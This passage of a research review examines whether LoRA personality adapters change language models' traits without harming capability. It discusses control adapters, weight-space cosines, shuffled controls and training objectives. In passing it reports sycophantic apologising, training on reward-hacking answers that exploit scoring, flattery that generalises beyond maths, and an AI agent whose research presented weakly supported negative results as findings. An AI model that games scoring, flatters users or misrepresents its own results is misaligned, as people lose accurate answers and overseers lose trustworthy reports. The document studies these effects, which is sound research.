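For five of the six models, the evidence that an adapter changes personality comes from questionnaire answers, which can differ from how a model behaves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a gap between questionnaire scores and human ratings of what the models wrote. Baines and colleagues raise similar worries about TRAIT. They say that some of its questions suit a person better than an AI assistant, and that a highly neurotic model might answer that it isn't neurotic because it treats neuroticism as bad.

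### The traits move together

On Llama, where the LLM judge rated free-form answers, each of the ten adapters moved its target trait in the intended direction, and moved it more than any other trait, but the other traits moved too. The researchers list several possible reasons: the training procedure has effects of its own, the constitutions could be better, the teacher may associate one trait with another, and the traits correlate in people and so presumably in the training text.

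*Big Five factor adapters* reports results for adapters retrained on another model, Qwen3.5-4B, using slightly reworked versions of the same descriptions. The retraining used only the first training stage, a single random seed and 24 test prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise. The table shows each change as a percentage of the room left on the judge's 1-to-7 scale. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism, and intellect stands in for openness.

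| Adapter | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High extraversion | +64 | +39 | −35 | −12 | −28 |
| Low extraversion | −21 | −4 | −9 | +27 | −6 |
| High agreeableness | +7 | +60 | −26 | +19 | −27 |
| Low agreeableness | −11 | −36 | −10 | +1 | −10 |
| High conscientiousness | −4 | −5 | +35 | +8 | −8 |
| Low conscientiousness | −20 | −7 | −48 | −33 | −27 |
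| Low neuroticism | −7 | −8 | −6 | +10 | −15 |
| High neuroticism | −12 | 0 | −22 | −26 | −16 |
| High openness | −7 | −6 | −35 | −13 | +68 |
| Low openness | −4 | −16 | −13 | −5 | −23 |

Eight of the ten adapters changed the intended trait more than any other trait. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) reports seven or eight out of ten for three other ways of building the adapters. The low-extraversion adapter raised emotional stability by more than it lowered extraversion, perhaps because a quiet answer also seems calm.

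Nine of the ten adapters lowered conscientiousness, and nine lowered intellect. The exception in each case was the adapter meant to raise that trait. Correlations between human traits can't easily explain this, because a trait that falls when extraversion goes up should not also fall when extraversion goes down. The training could have had a common effect across adapters, or the high starting scores could explain the drops. The unmodified model already scored about 5.6 out of 7 on both traits, and almost any disturbance might lower a score that high.

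The percentages also make the adapters look better than they are. A score of 5.6 leaves 1.4 points of room above and 4.6 below, so a 1% decrease is about three times as many points as a 1% increase. On the judge's scale, the high-openness adapter raised intellect by about 1.0 point and lowered conscientiousness by about 1.6. The plots in *Persona Cartography* also run from −100% to 100%, and Llama's openness starts at 2 on a scale from −4 to 4. If those percentages also measure the room left, a one-point rise in openness would appear as 50% and a one-point fall as 17%.

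### Scaling, reversing and adding the adapters

As with task vectors, an experimenter can add several adapters to the model at once, each at its own scale. Across the six models, Baines and colleagues found that the effect on the target trait mostly kept increasing as they raised a single adapter's scale, and that a negative scale reversed the effect. On Gemma 3 27B, subtracting the high-neuroticism adapter affected frustration much as adding the low-neuroticism adapter did, and vice versa. With Sun and colleagues' task vectors, by contrast, subtracting a low-trait vector lowered the trait instead of raising it. The two projects differ in data and training method, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the subtraction inside DPO is a plausible reason for the improvement.

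Combining two adapters also worked fairly well. With both the low-conscientiousness and high-extraversion adapters, Llama scored close to what it did with the first alone on conscientiousness and with the second alone on extraversion. The three untargeted traits were harder to predict. The researchers also tried a grid of scales for the openness and neuroticism adapters and could move the two traits relatively independently.

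They describe the combined effects as approximately additive. *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), from the later project that trained 134 adapters, concludes that the behavioural effects of mixtures do not add. Even perfect additivity would not make the traits separate. Suppose two adapters aimed at other traits always lower conscientiousness, one by a point and the other by half a point. Together they could lower it by exactly one and a half points, and each would still have a side effect.

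### The control adapter changes behaviour too

The control adapter went through the same two stages, with a constitution that instructed the model not to vary on any of the five traits, so it should have had little effect. The researchers tested this by measuring how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly told it that it was mistaken. The high-agreeableness adapter raised the rate of these needless apologies, and the control adapter raised it by almost as much.

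Without the control, the results would have suggested that agreeableness causes sycophancy. In an invented example, the original model apologises needlessly 20% of the time, the control 38% and the agreeable model 40%. The agreeable model's raw effect is 20 percentage points, but only 2 of them go beyond what the procedure produces without a target trait. Comparison with a random vector of the same size would not have shown this, because a random vector doesn't reproduce the effects of fine-tuning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a reviewer made the same objection to an AI agent's attempt at the question, because the attempt had only a random control.

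Baines and colleagues suggest, however, that the instruction to hold every trait steady may itself change how the model answers. It still describes a character, and someone who is moderate in everything might well apologise to keep the peace. Something else in the procedure could also be responsible, and the second stage, with its hours of talk about the self, is an obvious candidate. Training another control on the teacher's ordinary answers, with no constitution, and measuring apologies after each stage could help distinguish these explanations.

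Either way, the adapters' effects on behaviour can be attributed to a trait only after subtracting the control's effect. The same applies to the trait scores, because the control shifted the model's persona somewhat.

### Capability falls as the scales add up

At moderate scales, single adapters often didn't lower Llama's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and otherwise lowered them only slightly. Larger scales lowered performance, but much less in the larger models. For every model except Llama, the evidence for this comes only from MMLU.

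The difference between small and large models suggests, but doesn't establish, that large models separate traits from capability better. A given scale may also change a large model's traits less, which would partly explain why it keeps its MMLU score. Plotting the MMLU loss against the change in the trait, instead of against the scale, would settle the question.

The maths test may also have been undemanding. The researchers list GSM8K among their multiple-choice benchmarks, which they score by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. If they scored GSM8K this way, the model didn't have to write out its working, and the test lost most of its sensitivity to steering. The format can also overstate the loss of ability, because a model that has become wordy may know the right answer but fail to respond with a bare letter.

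The strongest test of capability used Llama with five adapters loaded at once, one for each trait, at random scales. MMLU accuracy fell as the sum of the five scales rose. The loss was probably small up to a sum of about 2. Beyond that, a loss became much more likely, but its size was hard to predict and depended on which adapters were combined.

Sun and colleagues' merged vectors also began to harm instruction-following at a sum of about 2. The agreement may be a coincidence, as the two thresholds come from different tests and the adapters may not be equally strong. Still, it is a little surprising that a plain sum predicts the damage. Five adapters of equal length at right angles to one another, each at a scale of 0.4, would together move the weights by 0.4 × √5, or about 0.9 times the length of one adapter. That is less than a single adapter does at full strength. Only a part shared by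 all five, like the one in Sun and colleagues' vectors, would be added at a strength of 2. If the sum really is the better predictor, that shared part is a more likely cause of the damage than the traits. Running the control adapter by itself at a scale of 2 on MMLU would test this directly.

### Advice can change with the character

None of these benchmarks measures whether an adapted model still gives the same advice. An informal test on "talkie", a model trained only on text from before 1930, suggests that it may not. To train adapters for talkie, the researchers had to rewrite the constitutions in the language of the period. Coherence was worse than in modern models, and some adapters did not produce their trait.

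The low-conscientiousness adapter did work. One prompt asked how to resist going back to a distracting place or habit. The original model's answer was to find a strong counter-attraction, such as hunting and fishing for a man addicted to gaming. With the adapter at a scale of 1, the answer was to turn away from the habit and seek more pleasant company. At 1.5, the answer gave no advice and instead described, in the first person, keeping away from distractions because they are irritating. At 2, the full answer was "by not going back." A careless adviser probably would put in less effort, so these answers portray the trait well. But the useful content is gone, and a coherence score would not detect the loss because the last answer is still coherent.

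### Frustration, refusals and long conversations

To measure frustration, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B impossible problems over eight turns. Soligo and colleagues had found that the model grows increasingly desperate in this situation. A judge scored each response, and the researchers recorded the average score and the share of responses scoring above 5. The high-neuroticism adapter raised both measures and the low-neuroticism adapter lowered them, but the control adapter also changed both.

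The remaining rates are for Llama. On CoCoNot, which measures how often a model complies with requests it should decline, lowering agreeableness raised compliance. The researchers note that their constitution defines agreeableness partly as compliance, but also as altruism. On WildJailbreak, which mixes disguised harmful requests with harmless ones, raising agreeableness reduced compliance with the harmful requests and increased refusals of the harmless ones. Raising conscientiousness had only small effects on either rate. A scaled combination of the two adapters reduced compliance with harmful requests while barely increasing refusals of harmless ones.

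They also compared an adapter with activation capping, the method Lu and colleagues used to keep a model in character. In 15-turn conversations, a system prompt asking for low openness worked at first, but openness then drifted back to its usual level. Capping and the low-openness adapter both kept it down throughout. Coherence was slightly higher with the adapter than with capping, from the first turn on. The researchers did not match the strength of the interventions, and they ran only two sets of ten conversations for each, so this doesn't show that changing weights preserves coherence better than changing activations.

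### What the angles between adapters show

Baines and colleagues compared the adapters' weight changes and found that every raising adapter had a negative cosine with the lowering adapter for the same trait. Because the adapters were roughly equal in length, the two in each pair share less than half of their squared length, by the formula that gave about 65% for a cosine of 0.3 in Sun and colleagues' vectors. Some adapters for different traits had high cosines with each other, which the researchers say may reflect shared behaviour.

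Opposed adapters can have negative cosines without being exact opposites. In the Qwen retraining, *Big Five factor adapters* reports angles of 65 to 83 degrees between the high and low adapters for each trait, ignoring sign. The absolute cosines range from 0.43 for extraversion to 0.13 for neuroticism. The typical pair among the ten adapters was 83 degrees apart, so the high and low neuroticism adapters were hardly more closely related than a random pair.

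Small cosines may mean little here. persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*, an earlier, separate set for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, includes four adapters trained on the same data with different random seeds. The average cosine among these four was only about 0.12, and their average cosine with neuroticism-lowering adapters was about 0.03.

The researchers also ran a principal component analysis on eleven points, the ten adapters plus the original model at zero. On each of the first four components, the adapters that raise and lower a given trait lay on opposite sides of the original model. On the tenth and last component, all ten adapters lay together, away from the original model. The researchers wondered whether this component was a bias from the training procedure.

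The last component would separate the original model from the adapters even if the training had no bias. For example, suppose three unrelated adapters sit at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the original model sits at (0, 0, 0). Along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, all three adapters are at 0.58 and the original model is at 0. The four points also vary less along the diagonal than along any other direction, so the diagonal is the last component. The same holds for ten unrelated adapters of equal length, and it still holds if opposed adapters have a negative cosine. The apology rates are much better evidence that the training has a bias.

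When the researchers tried to clean up the adapters by shifting them along this direction, the traits disappeared. The toy case may also partly explain this, since its direction consists only of the three traits. Moving the first adapter to zero along the diagonal gives (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), which has less of its own trait and negative amounts of the others. With ten adapters, this effect would remove only about a tenth of the trait, so it can't be the full explanation.

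### One component per matrix is enough

The main adapters have rank 64. Baines and colleagues found that reducing the rank after training, even to 1, largely preserved both the trait change and the benchmark performance. At rank 1, as in the toy model's LoRA update, the change to each matrix adds a single fixed direction to that matrix's output, in an amount that depends on the activation.

A trait therefore doesn't need a complicated change to any one matrix, but it may still need changes to many, because the adapter alters matrices throughout the network (248 in the Qwen retraining). The researchers leave open whether lowering the rank has side effects. If the off-target changes were mostly in the 63 discarded components, a rank-1 adapter would also produce fewer of them, which would be easy to check.

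In another test they applied the adapters to blends of Llama's chat version with its base version, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. The adapters still worked on a blend with only 25% of the chat version, so they evidently don't depend on the full assistant character. Below 25% the questionnaire scores got worse, but a model so close to the base version may just be bad at answering questionnaires.

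### Four factors found without naming traits first

The Big Five describe people, and there is no strong reason for a language model's behaviour to vary in the same ways. The researchers therefore also looked for traits without choosing them in advance. They had Llama hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with a simulated user, drawing the user's character at random from 25 types and the situation from 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-option questions. The researchers then used factor analysis, in a version that allows factors to correlate, to look for groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together across the conversations.

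Four factors emerged: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (a tendency to hedge). The answers within each factor were reasonably consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. The factors partly reappeared in other models and when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the questionnaire about the same conversations.

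These factors describe how one model's behaviour varies between users and scenarios, so they may partly reflect topic. Even if the model's character stays the same, it should hedge more in a conversation about a medical worry than in one about a birthday party, so the epistemic caution factor could partly measure which scenarios call for caution.

The researchers tested only one of the new factors, and it was no easier to separate than the old ones. They trained one adapter to raise initiative, the factor that accounted for the most variation, and another to lower it. The raising adapter worked, while the lowering adapter was weaker and less specific. Both reduced epistemic caution.

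## Whether weight directions reflect the trait, the training text or the training run

Two LoRA adapters can learn the same trait from the same data and still have a cosine similarity near zero, because each training run starts from a different random initialization. A low cosine similarity between a persona adapter and a maths adapter therefore doesn't show that persona is separate from maths. The adapters in *Persona Cartography* also had low cosine similarities, and we can't interpret them until we know what causes them.

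The most detailed evidence comes from a follow-up project that trained 100 personality adapters on Qwen2.5-3B and then 134 on Qwen3.5-4B. The persona-curvature wiki (2026), which the language model Claude compiled from the project's files in September 2026, documents the work. The project also has a companion website and an unfinished blog post, but it has not been peer reviewed. All of its results are preliminary, and the wiki's *Source contradictions* lists more than twenty places where the project's files contradict each other. The results are still useful because the project ran several controls that are rare in published work on persona adapters.

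### Why two runs of the same trait look unrelated

In a LoRA update BA, A starts random and B starts at zero. If training changes B a lot and A very little, the random starting values of A determine which parts of the activation the adapter can respond to. This happened in the 134 adapters, where A moved by only about 1.5% of its length, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Weight-space geometry*.

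Those adapters have rank r = 64, and the model's activations contain d = 2,560 numbers. Suppose the training data call for a change G to some weight matrix. An adapter with a fixed A can make only the part of G that acts on its own 64 directions. Call that part GP, where P is the projection onto those directions. A second run from another random start makes GP′ instead. A random projection onto r of d dimensions keeps a share r/d of the squared length on average, while the overlap between the two runs has to pass through both projections:

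|GP|² ≈ |GP′|² ≈ (r/d)|G|²

GP · GP′ ≈ (r/d)²|G|²

cos(GP, GP′) ≈ (r/d)² / (r/d) = r/d = 64/2560 = 0.025

Each run has learned as much of G as it could, and yet the two updates are 88.6 degrees apart.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft post on the project's persona-curvature wiki, describes retraining 40 of the traits on the same data from a second random start. The two adapters for the same trait had an average cosine of only 0.018. This was still enough to identify the trait, since each new adapter was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133. The similarities between traits were also nearly the same in both runs, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two sets of cosines.

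The researchers misread this result at first. They had decided in advance that two runs of one trait should have a cosine of at least 0.24, the average for different traits at the same end of the same Big Five factor. The runs fell far below that, and the analysis script labelled the geometry "seed noise". The researchers withdrew their claim about individual traits on 22 August and reinstated it the same evening, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Timeline* (2026). But the 0.24 came from adapters that shared a random start. Across different starts, the same kind of pair averages about 0.006, which is the fortyfold shrinkage that the formula predicts.

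Suppose someone trains a cheerful adapter and a maths adapter from different random starts, finds a cosine of 0.02 between them, and reports that cheerfulness and maths are independent. That conclusion would be unjustified, because two cheerful adapters trained from different random starts would have about the same cosine. Activation vectors have a related problem, since parts of them that don't affect the model's behaviour still affect their cosines, but the effect on weight directions is large and predictable.

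One fix is to start every adapter from the same A. Another is to compare what the adapters write into the model instead of what they read from it. *Capability Vectors*, AlexWortega's collection of 28 maths adapters for Qwen3-4B, reports low cosines between runs that differed only in their random start, but the main direction that each adapter added to the output agreed at 0.99. This makes sense if A is mostly random and the learning happens in B. Averaging the weights of the two runs also did not hurt performance, which suggests that they had found much the same solution.

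Not all differences between runs are superficial, though. *SeedLoRA* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapters trained on the same task from different random starts often have complementary strengths, and it introduces a method for fusing them on that basis. The formula also depends on A staying nearly constant during training, and it doesn't apply to full fine-tuning, which has no A matrix.

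### The training text has almost the same structure

For the earlier set of 100 adapters, the researchers used Goldberg's markers, a list of 100 adjectives such as "warm" and "careless" that psychologists have assigned to the ends of the Big Five factors. For each adjective, a larger language model wrote pairs of answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite, without naming the trait. The researchers then used DPO to train one adapter per adjective to prefer the answers that showed the trait.

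All 100 adapters learned from the same 214 prompts in the same order. The persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* explains that the researchers gave up 16% of their data to do this. If each trait had its own prompts, they could have mistaken differences in topic for differences in personality. The adapters also started from the same random initialization, which makes the cosines between them meaningful. Changing only the order of the data gave a cosine of 0.855 between two adapters for the same trait, compared with 0.099 between different traits.

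Adapters for the same end of a personality factor had an average cosine of 0.450, and those for opposite ends had −0.209. Factor analysis recovered five groups, each of which matched one of the Big Five better than it matched the others. The matches were only moderate, and none reached a congruence (a cosine between two lists of factor loadings) of 0.85, the minimum psychologists usually require before they call two factors similar.

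The researchers then asked whether they needed the adapters at all. They turned the training answers into embeddings, subtracted the average embedding of the rejected answers from that of the preferred ones, and put the resulting 100 vectors through the same factor analysis:

| Factor | Match from adapter weights | Match from training text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| Agreeableness | 0.818 | 0.801 |
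| Conscientiousness | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Emotional stability | 0.704 | 0.593 |
| Intellect | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| Average | 0.750 | 0.731 |

A small embedding model with no access to the adapters recovered the Big Five from the training texts about as well as the weights did. When the researchers trained another 100 adapters on Qwen3-4B from the same texts, the weights averaged 0.742. Text alone also placed opposite traits in opposite directions when the researchers subtracted the rejected answers, contrary to another of their predictions. With only the preferred answers, even opposite traits had a similarity of 0.793, because every answer sounded like a helpful assistant.

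This seriously weakens the claim that a language model organises personality in its weights the way people do. The Big Five came from how English speakers use trait words. The model that wrote the answers learned English, its answers reflect those associations, and the adapters learned from its answers. The adapters could therefore be arranged this way even if Qwen had no personality structure of its own.

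The test shows that the geometry of the weights can't be used to distinguish a trait from wording, so it doesn't establish that the adapters contain wording instead of a trait. An embedding model can pick up warmth in a text as well as vocabulary, so the text's structure may itself reflect traits. Answers about the same traits by several human writers with different habits would help, because a trait should survive a change of writer more reliably than a verbal habit.

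In blind comparisons with the original model, a judge picked these adapters' answers as the better examples of their traits 67% of the time on average, but only 54% of the time for conscientiousness, barely above chance. The researchers' explanation is that a single reply can't show punctuality or tidiness. An adapter can therefore have a clear position among the others while barely changing the text the model writes.

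### What shuffling the training data shows

*The null control arms*, in the persona-curvature wiki, describes two sets of controls for the 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B. For one set, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in exactly half of each trait's pairs, so these adapters saw the same prompts and texts as the real ones, but the data no longer favoured either end of the trait. For the other, they left the data intact and gave each dataset the name of a different trait.

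They measured separation as the average cosine within a Big Five factor, with the sign reversed for opposite traits, minus the average cosine between factors. They also estimated the effective number of dimensions the adapters span.

| Adapters | Separation by factor | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Real traits (134) | 0.1216 | 25.7 |
| Half the preferences swapped (100) | 0.0001 | 99.0 |
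| Trait names exchanged (100) | 0.0080 | 24.1 |

The swapped adapters went through the same training on the same words, but showed none of the structure. The structure therefore needs data in which one kind of answer is consistently preferred, and doesn't come from the prompts, the shared random start or mere exposure to the vocabulary.

Exchanging the adapters' names is a weaker test than it seems, because an adapter never sees its name during training. The control checks the researchers' analysis, not what the adapter learned. As expected, the researchers recovered the factors almost exactly when they relabelled each adapter by its actual training data.

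These figures are from retrained controls. The researchers discarded an earlier set of 240 control updates because they had scaled all of them wrongly. In the next round, they accidentally left out two small terms of the training objective used for the real adapters, but correcting this barely changed the result. Neither control separates a trait from the writing habits that go with it, because swapping the answers removes both.

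A better test compares training with prompting. The researchers gave the unmodified model each trait's written description as a system prompt, averaged its activations over its answers to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without the system prompt. The arrangement of the resulting 134 vectors correlated at 0.70 with the arrangement of the adapters. When the researchers aligned the two sets on five factors, the positions in one explained 74% of the variation in the other, compared with 4% for shuffled positions.

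Prompting involves no training run and none of the teacher's answers, so quirks of either can't explain the agreement. But the same written descriptions served as the prompts and as the teacher's instructions. If the description of "warm" mentions hugs, that detail could affect both the prompted model and the adapter. The draft post acknowledges this and recommends using independently written descriptions and new questions. The agreement is still the project's best evidence that a trait adapter contains something the model already associates with the trait.

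### A direction that comes from the training procedure

The adapters in *Persona Cartography* had a further stage of training on texts in which the model reflects on itself, which is one possible reason the control adapter apologised so readily. The later project repeated this stage for all 134 traits and examined what it added to the weights.

Each of these self-reflection updates had a cosine of about 0.39 with a single shared direction, whatever the trait. About 15% of each update's squared length (0.39 squared) therefore lay along that direction. When the researchers added the shared direction to the original model, it stopped offering advice such as "Here are a few options for the message" and began answers with lines like "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". The share of answers in first-person character rose from 0 to 46%.

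So the training procedure can give a model a recognisable way of speaking that isn't tied to any particular trait. The average of the 134 adapters from preference training had a similar effect at half the strength. Nobody has measured whether the shared direction also increases apologies. At the time of the draft, the researchers were still running self-reflection training without any trait, which would show whether the direction comes from playing a persona or from training on the model's own writing in general.

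### An AI agent's study of personas

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* includes another attempt at persona research, by an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent worked on its own and had six days and $3,000 of credit for language-model calls. The researchers who wrote an unpublished paper on the same question gave the result 2 out of 6 overall, with 3 out of 4 for originality and 1 out of 4 for clarity.

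The agent did all the engineering without help, but it judged poorly what would count as an answer. In both projects the researchers set, agents rejected their hypotheses based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the negative results as substantive findings. They also left more than half of their credit for model calls unspent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way, so the grading wasn't blind. But the organisers of the test also call both papers "unambiguously of poor quality", so the agent's persona study adds little to the evidence on separability.

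### A component that lowers both conduct and coherence

The 100 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B also gave a more direct hint about whether persona is distinct from capability. The direction along which they differed most, their first principal component, ran roughly from good to bad, with "steady", "careful" and "helpful" at one end and "unintelligent", "sloppy" and "careless" at the other. It didn't correspond to any single Big Five factor.

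The researchers added this direction to the model and had a judge score the answers for conduct (whether the model behaved acceptably) and for coherence. For the control, they mixed the same adapters in shuffled proportions and removed the three largest components. A scale of 1 means the added vector is as long as one adapter.

| Scale | Conduct, first component | Coherence, first component | Conduct, control |
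|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.97 | 6.56 | 7.97 |
| 2 | 7.94 | 7.22 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 6.47 | 6.00 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 5.12 | 4.78 | 7.84 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 1.47 | 5.97 |

Coherence collapsed at a scale of 8 along the first component, but not until 32 for the control. According to the persona wiki, this means the direction "carries competence as well as values". Taken at face value, the result is evidence against a clean separation between persona and capability.

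This result calls for some caution, for two reasons. Some of the adapters at the bad end learned to sound unintelligent and sloppy, and a model that portrays those traits well will ramble, so the loss of coherence may be the trait itself. The judge also scored conduct and coherence together at first, and the two scores correlated at 0.743. When the researchers had them scored separately, the share of answers that were coherent but badly behaved didn't change, though it was small to begin with, peaking at 12.5% (four of 32 answers).

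The component also depends partly on the method. Principal component analysis requires directions to be at right angles. When the researchers allowed the factors to correlate, as the Big Five do, the similarity between the strongest factor and a general good-to-bad scale fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Steering along the five separate factors did not reproduce the bad behavior. One made the model manic, and another made it fill its answers with "like, I mean, I guess".

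The researchers predicted that the first component of the 134 adapters would again produce bad conduct, but it didn't. At high scales the model stopped writing sentences. The test wasn't an exact repeat, because this first component puts "unsystematic" at the same end as "pleasant" and "sympathetic", so it isn't a scale from good to bad.

The new set does show that some traits are easier to isolate than others. Personality in weight space's *Behaviour*, a page on the companion site, compares how far each of five factor directions moved its main judged trait with how far it moved the other four on average:

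| Factor direction | Trait it moved most | Ratio to the average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 10.1 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 4.4 |
| Imagination | Intellect | 4.2 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 2.8 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 1.1 |

Steering warmth changed almost nothing else, while steering fearful withdrawal moved all the traits about equally. According to the draft post, steering towards the low end of any factor also lowered conscientiousness and intellect. These are the two traits closest to capability, though the scores are a judge's impressions rather than test results. Whether a persona direction is separate from capability therefore seems to depend on the trait. Warmth may well be separate at moderate strength, but carefulness probably isn't.

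The page also corrects the project's description of the scale. An audit found that a scale of 1 in these runs was half the length of one adapter, not the full length, so the largest scale used for the table, 2, was the length of one adapter. The correction doesn't affect the ratios. A bigger problem is that a length limit cut off about 59% of the answers mid-sentence.

### Maths training that doesn't appear on the persona map

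For the project's most direct comparison of persona and capability, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above its own average. They used the same LoRA set-up as for the persona adapters so that the updates would be comparable.

The persona-curvature wiki's *Behaviour and interventions* reports that the maths update was about half as long as a persona adapter but had almost no component along the persona directions. The component was even smaller than expected for a persona adapter from a different random start. The judge still detected a small change in the model's behaviour on the personality questions.

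The judged change counts against reading this as evidence that maths ability lies outside the part of weight space that holds personality, because behaviour changed without a corresponding move on the map. A second experiment is stronger evidence against that reading. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on School of Reward Hacks, about a thousand harmless tasks with answers that exploit how they are scored, and another copy on honest answers. They expected cheating to register as a change of personality, which would prove that the map could detect one.

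The two updates pointed 77 degrees apart, so the models had learned different things, but each update moved only about 1% as far on the persona map as a trait adapter does. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judge rated the cheating model 0.36 points lower on agreeableness and 0.39 lower on conscientiousness, but with 24 prompts neither difference was statistically significant. The maths training may not have changed the model's character, but the small movement on the map is weak evidence of this, because there is no case of ordinary training that does show up there.

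### The training objective can turn an update by itself

Differences in training method are a simpler explanation for why neither update appeared on the map, because the method alone can change an update's direction. The persona adapters were trained mainly by DPO, the maths adapter by reinforcement learning, and the reward-hacking adapters by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers.

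In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (ICML 2026), Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues tested this on maths by training the same model on the same data with each of six objectives. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or reweight the wrong solutions produced nearly identical weight updates, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. The DPO update was nearly at right angles to them.

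*Capability Vectors*, which appears to come from the same project, adds reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh attempts. The GRPO update from this training had a cosine of about 0.02 with every update learned from the fixed solutions, including DPO's. A version of GRPO that learned from the fixed solutions had a cosine of 0.71 to 0.80 with the supervised group. So most of the change in direction came from training on the model's own attempts, not from the GRPO formula.

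If DPO and GRPO updates are almost at right angles even when both come from maths training, then a DPO persona update and a GRPO maths update will probably be at right angles too, however persona and maths are related. The difference in training method is enough to explain the empty spot on the persona map.

Some of these differences may come more from training settings than from objectives. A tenfold change in learning rate lowered the cosine between two runs with the same objective to about 0.55. The updates from fresh attempts were also about ten times shorter than the others. The persona-curvature project found that small changes to an objective hardly matter. Adding the two minor terms missing from the controls left the cosine at 0.954 when the random start was the same.

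The accuracy figures for the same maths adapters contain a warning for persona research:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 94.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.6% |
| GRPO on fixed solutions | 87.3% |
| DPO | 94.2% |
| GRPO on fresh attempts | 93.7% |

Fine-tuning on maths made the model worse at maths. Nikolich and colleagues describe DPO as the only one of their six objectives that was meaningfully more accurate, but compared with the original model it merely avoided the damage. (On AIME 2026, a much harder competition, their abstract gives DPO 30% while the adapter page gives it 13.3%. The contest has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of five.)

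If a model scores six points lower on GSM8K with a supervised persona adapter, the persona may have nothing to do with the drop. Likewise, if a persona adapter trained with DPO doesn't lower the score, that may be because of DPO. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*. Reinforcement learning on maths problems slightly improved maths performance and slightly lowered scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU, and supervised fine-tuning on the same problems made both changes larger. A control adapter therefore has to match the persona adapter's training objective as well as its data and size.

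Training the same trait in two ways has an even stronger effect. The persona-curvature wiki's *Structure of the stage-two adapter space* reports an average cosine of 0.0002 between the preference update and the self-reflection update for a given trait. The two stages used different random starts, but dividing by 0.025 to allow for that still gives less than 0.01. By the cosine test, the two updates for a trait such as "warm" would be independent. The relations among the traits were nonetheless similar in the two stages, with a correlation of 0.81.

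A fair comparison of persona and capability would train both adapters with the same objective and from the same random initialisation. It would also include a second persona adapter and a second maths adapter, each trained on different texts from the first. If the two maths updates had a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the maths and persona updates had one of 0.02, the low similarity would be evidence that persona and maths updates differ by more than their training texts.

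### Sycophancy learned from correct maths

Another approach is to put the persona and the capability into the same training texts and try to keep only one of them. The persona-curvature project began this way. The persona-curvature wiki's *The drift experiment* describes training Qwen2.5-3B on 600 school-level maths problems whose solutions were correct but full of flattery. A judge then scored the model's sycophancy from 0 to 10 on 150 prompts unrelated to maths. The score rose from 1.8 to 9.2.

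The flattery evidently wasn't tied to maths, even though all the training examples of it were about maths. This is the reverse of the worry that topics leak into persona directions, and it resembles how training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious in general conversation.

The researchers tried to block the sycophancy by restricting how the weights could change during training. They scored 19 training variants, and none of the weight restrictions made any difference. Sycophancy stayed at 1.9 when they instead used a KL penalty, which raises the training loss when the model's word probabilities differ from the original model's.

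The failure fits the rest of the project's evidence. If training can write the same trait into the weights along many nearly unrelated directions, blocking one leaves the others available, whereas a penalty on the output applies to all of them. But a KL penalty also limits whatever else the training would have changed. Only the model's maths score under the penalty could show whether it had learned the maths without the flattery or had hardly learned from the solutions.

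## Edits without training: one direction, three attention heads, a subnetwork

If a persona or style depends on one small part of a language model, an engineer could edit that part without changing the rest, and avoid the side effects of training. Three papers from 2026 claim to have found such parts: a single direction for each chat style, three attention heads that shape many personas, and a subset of weights for each personality type. Work from ICML 2026 also traces sycophancy to one matrix.

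It is much easier to show that a component controls a trait than to show that it does nothing else. Suppose that in the toy model of warmth, medicine and length, one component detects that the user is upset and adds (2, 0, 1) to the activation. Removing it makes answers to upset users blunt, and strengthening it makes them warmer. An experimenter who measures only warmth will correctly conclude that the component controls warmth. But it also makes the answers longer, and later components may use its output to determine whether the model suggests seeing a doctor. To detect these other effects, the experimenter has to test other behaviour after the edit, with tests that would register the damage, and compare the results with those of an equally large edit elsewhere in the network.

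Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens, and each layer has a few dozen working in parallel. In Llama-2-13B, *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) found heads that affect sycophancy and attend strongly to the user's words "I don't think that's right." But an average of 0.54 of their attention went to the remaining tokens, which suggests that they also gather information from the rest of the message.

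### A style direction written into the weights

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, find a style direction in the model's activations and use it to edit the weights. They run the model on 10,000 harmless instructions, once with a system prompt describing a style and once with no system prompt, and record the activations at the last token. The average difference, scaled to length one, is the style direction r. Because the baseline has no system prompt, rather than one for the opposite style, r also includes any effect that all long system prompts have on the activations.

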